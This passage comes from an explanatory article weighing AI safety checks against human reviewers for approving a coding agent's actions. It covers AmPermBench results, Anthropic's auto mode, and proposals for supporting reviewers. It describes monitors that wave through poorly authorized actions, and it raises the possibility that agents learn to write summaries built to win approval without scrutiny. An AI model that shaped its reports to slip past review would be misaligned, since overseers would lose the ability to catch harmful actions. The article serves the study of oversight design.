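That is probably too optimistic for real use, because Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the benchmark's answer key. A user who didn't think to mention coworkers' files in the original request may not think of them when writing the limits either. The checks also made mistakes even when the instructions were complete. In one run, Codex's check approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized and of medium risk, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible.

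Nobody has tested people on AmPermBench, so these results don't show that human approval would work better, even though users know whose files they meant. Suppose people would catch 60% of its ambiguous unauthorized actions, about the rate in Yan's study of people supervising an assistant, and 11% of obvious ones. The check catches 19% of the ambiguous actions and 89% of the obvious ones. People would then catch more overall only if at least two-thirds of bad actions were ambiguous. 60% is also a generous estimate, because Yan's participants saw only 18 actions, seven of them bad.

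### Replace the reviewer or support the reviewer

Supporters of replacing routine approvals can point out that people in Anthropic's test reviewed poorly even at the start of a session. According to Willison, Cat Wu of Anthropic said that with the check, the main risks are "far lower than the average human reviewer". A company can also improve a check for every user at once, as Anthropic did after Apollo's attacks, but it would have to train reviewers one at a time.

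Manual approval also has drawbacks besides the time it takes. Frequent prompts lead people to switch off permission checks, which then catch nothing. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default. At Nuro, agents run experiments overnight, which would be impossible if someone had to approve each step.

Mitchell and colleagues would accept much of this evidence but conclude that people review badly because current systems give them a task that nobody could do well for long. Removing routine approvals leaves people with rare and difficult cases and less practice at handling them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Careless approvals could also make future agents worse if developers train them on what users approve and the agents learn to write summaries that are easy to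 approve without checking.

They therefore want developers and employers to design systems and jobs around what reviewers need. Their proposals include:

- having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
- asking what assumption an approval rests on when the stakes are high
- grouping related actions so that people can judge them together
- planting known errors, and giving reviewers a break, a new task or more training when they miss them
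- having people regularly do the underlying work without AI
- giving the job of approval to someone who doesn't benefit from a yes, and dropping productivity targets that discourage careful reading

The proposals also include automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgment, so the two sides agree about part of the routine work. They disagree more about whether people will adapt without help. People learned how far to trust search engines, but Mitchell and colleagues reject the comparison because a search engine returns a page to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They also don't think better explanations are enough, since people rarely read them closely and the explanations can be wrong.

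The paper's case is weaker because most of its proposals come from other fields, and nobody has measured how much they would raise the hit rate at an approval gate. Some could backfire. The paper acknowledges that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well, and that users may dislike systems designed to make them think harder. If extra friction doubled the hit rate but led half of users to turn the gate off, the total number of bad actions caught would stay the same.

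The case for replacement has a matching weakness, because Anthropic tested people without any of this support. The reviewers worked in a practice environment, on prompts that earlier experiments suggest present the facts poorly. The test shows that the check beats an unsupported reviewer at spotting obvious dangers, but not how a supported reviewer would do on the commands that get past the check.

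Whether human review is worth its price depends on that second number, which doesn't have to be high. At a loss of $10,000, a person who reviews everything the check allows pays for their time if they catch 9% of what it missed. Testers caught 5%. If better prompts and working conditions raised this to 30% but doubled the reading time, reviewing everything would save about $330 in losses and cost $198. Reviewing only the 20 riskiest requests, if they held 80% of the remaining risk, would save about $264 and cost $40.

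Both sides would keep people involved when the stakes are high. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which can be worth the expense even when the reviewer is poor. If one production change in 100 is bad and a bad one costs $1 million, an unsupported reviewer who catches 5% of what the check misses saves an average of $57 per change, enough to pay for almost an hour of reading.

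An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when a session touches production systems and checks each step himself. Managers at other companies could likewise send only changes to production systems to a human reviewer, but they would have to make sure that the reviewer still gets enough practice to notice a bad one.
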